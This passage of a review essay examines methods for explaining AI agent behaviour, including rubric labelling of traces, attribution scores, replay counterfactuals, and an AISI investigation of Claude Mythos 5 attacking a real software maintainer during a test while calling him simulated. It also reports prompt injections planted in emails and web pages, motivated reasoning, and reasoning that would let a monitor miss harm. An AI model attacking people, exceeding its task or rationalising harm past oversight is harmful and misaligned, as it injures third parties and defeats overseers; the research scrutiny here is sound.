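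The classifier half of the study used two models trained to sort job adverts into IT jobs and others. It tested whether the words kept the same order of importance when the adverts were altered, using a rank correlation that is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one. The correlation was 0.86 for a linear model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The paper's summary quotes only the result for the linear model, the kind of model where attribution is easiest. High stability also doesn't show that a method is faithful to the model, since a method that always ranked the words alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

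The agents worked on the 50 customer-service tasks in TAU-bench Airline, such as rebooking a flight, and the 33 web-search tasks in AssistantBench. Without being told whether the run had succeeded, another language model, GPT-5, checked each trace for violations of six rubrics, which are written standards of good conduct. The state-tracking rubric, for example, requires the agent to keep its picture of the situation consistent. An agent would violate it by offering a flight that an earlier search had shown to be full.

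| Problem flagged in airline runs | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions did not fit the request | 63% | 42% |
| Inconsistent state tracking | 53% | 19% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Inconsistent state tracking had the largest gap in success rate. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs with this flag and 73.5 per cent of those without it.

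These percentages imply 19 failed runs and 31 successful ones, since the shares are all multiples of 1/19 for failed runs and 1/31 for successful runs, but the paper's own list has 22 failures and 28 successes. If the analysis counted three failed runs as successes, the correct figures for state tracking would be between 45 and 59 per cent of failed runs and between 11 and 21 per cent of successful ones, so the share would still be higher among failed runs.

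The pattern comes from only 50 runs. A standard test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.03 for state tracking, but with six unrelated labels, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance that at least one showed such a difference by accident.

The results for AssistantBench are much weaker, because only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. (The paper gives the success rate as 17.39 per cent, but it is 6 per cent.) GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither successful run, and Chaduvula and colleagues call this error a "hard blocker". But 15 flags assigned at random among the 33 runs would miss both successful runs 29 per cent of the time. They also call departing from the plan a hard blocker, based on one flagged run.

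### What the comparison with SHAP tested

Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by turning each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one for each rubric. They trained a small statistical model to predict success from these values and applied SHAP to it. The most influential rubrics were fit with the request (0.47), state tracking (0.42) and correct use of tools (0.41). SHAP did not show where a particular run had gone wrong, so they concluded that attribution can summarise many runs but cannot diagnose a single run.

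No method applied to the six values, including SHAP, could have found the step at which a run failed, because the values do not record when anything happened. SHAP explained the predictions of the small model, which took GPT-5's labels as input. The researchers never applied an attribution method to the agent's own input to explain one of its actions, so this experiment is not evidence for their conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, and the argument that a map of the input leaves out goals and consequences supports part of it.

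Chaduvula and colleagues did not report how often people agreed with GPT-5's labels. They acknowledge that the labels are partly subjective and support mainly correlational conclusions. For example, a hard task might cause an agent both to lose track of the situation and to fail.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no label read off a finished transcript can separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In their own work on attacks against agents, the harmful content had reached the agent through an online service's response in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks. That figure mostly reflected the benchmark's design, since 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks delivered the content that way, so it is little evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

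### Trajectory attribution

Trajectory attribution ranks the earlier parts of a trace, such as instructions, tool results and memories, by how much each contributed to a later action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, illustrate the need for it with a shop's agent that issues a refund nobody requested when a customer asks about a delayed parcel. Nothing in the run counts as an error, but the agent had stored a memory that past refunds earned high ratings.

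Two simple methods use the probability that the language model assigns to the action. The incremental method reveals the trace one part at a time and records how the probability changes:

incremental score of part i = log p(action | parts 1 to i) − log p(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

The leave-one-out method starts with the whole trace and removes one part:

leave-one-out score of part i = log p(action | all parts) − log p(action | all parts except i)

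Suppose the probability of a refund is 0.01 when the model has seen only its instructions. This and the other probabilities in the table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Part of the trace | Probability once revealed | Incremental score | Probability if removed | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Memory of high ratings for refunds | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
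| Agent's note, "Refunds please customers" | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The incremental method ranks the memory first. Leave-one-out ranks the agent's note first, because the note repeats what the memory contained and removing the memory alone changes little. The incremental method's weakness is that when two parts raise the probability only in combination, it attributes the entire increase to the later one.

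Both methods are forms of input attribution that score larger parts of the input. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to whole messages instead of words or pixels. The incremental method is the Shapley calculation for a single order, the one in which the parts entered the trace. As with the Mastermind agent, the input includes the history, so both methods can assign a score to a memory or a tool result from many steps earlier.

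But the scores still do not show the agent's goal. In the refund example, a high score for the memory would not show whether the agent was trying to please the customer or to raise its own ratings. Reasoning text adds another difficulty, because it can receive credit that should go to whatever prompted it. Wang and colleagues left reasoning models out of their study of hate-speech classifiers for this reason.

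Qian and colleagues use the incremental method to find influential parts and then score the sentences inside them. A sentence's score adds two quantities: how far the action's log-probability falls without the sentence, and how close the sentence alone comes to the log-probability given the full context. The full context cancels out of the sum, which leaves

sentence score = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | context without the sentence)

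In one of the eight test cases, a financial adviser agent instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The top-ranked sentence came from an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

To check the scores, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five marked. The method's top sentence was one of these sentences 94 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for leave-one-out. Like overlap with the human rationales in HateXplain, this agreement shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

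### The August 2026 benchmark

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from 1,351 traces. The agent did what the user wanted in 409 of them, did something unsafe in 532, and refused an unsafe request in 410. The unsafe actions were often caused by an instruction planted in an email or web page. Each trace has one labelled primary cause, and a tool call and its result count as a single part of the trace.

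A language model helped write the labels. Software checked that each cause came before its effect, a language model reviewed the content, and labels that failed went back for another round. The paper mentions human review in its list of contributions but not in its description of the procedure. The procedure also does not include removing the supposed cause and running the agent again. The "ground truth" is therefore a judgement about a finished transcript, which is the kind of evidence Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to. Chen and colleagues accept that some traces may have other plausible explanations.

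They tested the incremental and leave-one-out methods on 1,349 of the traces. The table shows the share of those traces in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Action to explain | Traces | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

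Chen and colleagues write that actions the user wanted were consistently the easiest to explain, but for leave-one-out they were the hardest.

The overall scores also overstate how well the methods find causes. In 511 traces, or 38 per cent, the labelled cause came immediately before the action. Always picking the part just before the action would therefore have beaten the incremental method without using a model. Leave-one-out outperformed the incremental method only on these traces, where it found the cause 92 per cent of the time. When at least one other part came between the cause and the action, leave-one-out was right in 30 per cent of traces and the incremental method in 32 per cent.

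For some unsafe actions, the labels include intermediate steps. An "attack chain" shows how harmful influence spread through the conversation, and an "execution chain" shows how the agent then carried out the action. Leave-one-out ranked between 64 and 90 per cent of the execution steps among its top three parts, depending on the source of the traces, but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack steps. Its explanations would therefore show a user how the agent did the harm more often than how someone had led the agent to do it.

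These results do not establish how faithful the methods are. When a method disagrees with a label, either could be wrong, and only rerunning the agent could show which.

### Running the agent again

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the decisive step in an agent's run by repeatedly having the agent redo one step and then continue to the end. Shah reports that language models asked to find the decisive step by reading a transcript were right only about 14 per cent of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark.

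Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides on a refund, issues it and confirms it. Redoing the decision might reduce refunds from 100 to 60 per cent of runs. Redoing the lookup would also reduce them to 60 per cent, even if the lookup made no difference, because the agent then redoes the decision too. Redoing the call that issues the refund changes nothing, since the agent has already decided. Shah therefore attributes the refund to the last step where redoing it still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

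Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame when a failure requires two mistakes together. In an artificial example, each of two steps went wrong with probability 0.3, and the run failed only if both went wrong. A fresh run would fail with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so the two mistakes together account for the remaining 0.91. The method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and gave almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. These examples have known answers, but they are tiny simulations, and Shah gives no comparable test on a real agent.

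In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrections to a step in a failed run, and the agent continues from each. If any correction leads to success, the method counts the step as responsible for the failure. This is useful for finding repairs but doubtful as a measure of blame, because a clever correction near the end could fix a run that had gone wrong much earlier.

A replay also has to reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored five copies of each state and continued each copy with a fixed rule instead of a language model. The copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the saved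 states didn't include the position in the random number sequence. When they restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

They therefore want researchers to report how closely an unaltered replay matches the original run. They also point out that editing a trace does not undo the agent's actions. If an agent has cancelled the wrong flight, deleting that mistake from its trace does not restore the booking, so the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen.

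Who appears to have written a text can affect a model's response as much as the text's content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared in a message from a user, a tool or a memory than when the identical claim appeared in their own reasoning.

### Written reasoning and changed facts

The reasoning in a trace often includes a goal, a belief and an expected result, which is the form of explanation people prefer. One way to test whether the reasoning is faithful is to change the facts a stated reason depends on and see whether the action changes too.

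The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used traces to explain an agent's behaviour after a security incident in July 2026, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during a test and described that person as part of the simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) introduces the investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full.

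In long runs, software periodically replaces the trace with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues produced a summary from just before a key action. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. From each version they did two things:

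- They resumed the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results, so nothing reached the outside world.
- They asked the model a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

They resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no added statements to all 16. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. Yet with all 16 added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

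If a belief that the maintainer was simulated had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it. The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, whereas an explicit prohibition usually changed its actions. Anyone who used the stated belief to predict the model's behaviour would have been wrong.

The gap is hard to interpret because a direct question may bring up something that plays no part in the model's work on a task. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked. The answers also depended on when the researchers asked. In the runs with all 16 statements, the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, Mythos 5's answers more often described the maintainer as simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

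The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated, and judged 15 kinds clearly invalid. The most common was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects have one too. All the invalid reasons they found pointed to a simulated maintainer, and so favoured continuing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable models from the same company. The researchers take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning that a model reaches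 a conclusion partly because it is useful for the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but had too little information about the training to test this.

The replays show how models tend to act when given such a summary, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the original attack. Some models noticed that the tool results were simulated, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison for this reason. They used a language model to classify the outputs, and all the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises.

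Written reasoning can still suggest what to test. In another 100 simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The reasoning of Opus 5, another Anthropic model, mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. If these stated reasons reflect what drove the decisions, removing the obstacles should make Mythos 5 attack more often and have little effect on Opus 5. Järviniemi and colleagues raise the first possibility, and replaying the scenarios without the obstacles could test both predictions.

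### What a non-expert could use

Written reasoning is the easiest of these explanations to read, and it needs no extra software. But invalid reasons can sound sensible to anyone who does not know the field, and they can mislead software too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitoring program would probably have missed the harmful behaviour because the model's reasoning justified its actions.

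A rubric label such as "inconsistent state tracking" means little to an airline's customer, so it would need translating. "The agent forgot that you had already cancelled the return flight" would be clear, but it requires a judge that can identify the step where this happened. A ranked list of earlier messages is easy to display, but people would probably read it like a saliency map and take the top item to be the agent's reason. The benchmark results suggest that the top item is often wrong when the cause lies further back in the trace.

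A non-expert could understand the result of a replay, even without being able to set one up: "Without the memory about ratings, the agent issued a refund in 2 of 20 runs instead of 18." This counterfactual specifies a change and shows how reliably it affects the agent's decision. It would be most useful if the person could choose the change, as users of TalkToAgent can for the water tanks.

Chaduvula and colleagues leave testing with people to future work. Chen and colleagues tested their methods only against labels, and Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on simulated examples. The five people in Qian and colleagues' study supplied the correct answers and did not have to use the explanations. These studies do not show whether any of these aids would help a customer or manager understand an agent better.

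A suitable experiment could adapt the ASQ-IT study, in which students looked for a planted fault. Researchers could give an agent a misleading memory and confirm by replay that it changes the agent's actions. They could then show each participant either the plain trace, the agent's reasoning, a ranking of earlier messages, or the replay results. All participants would predict what the agent will do in a new case, with and without the memory, and the researchers would check these predictions against replays.
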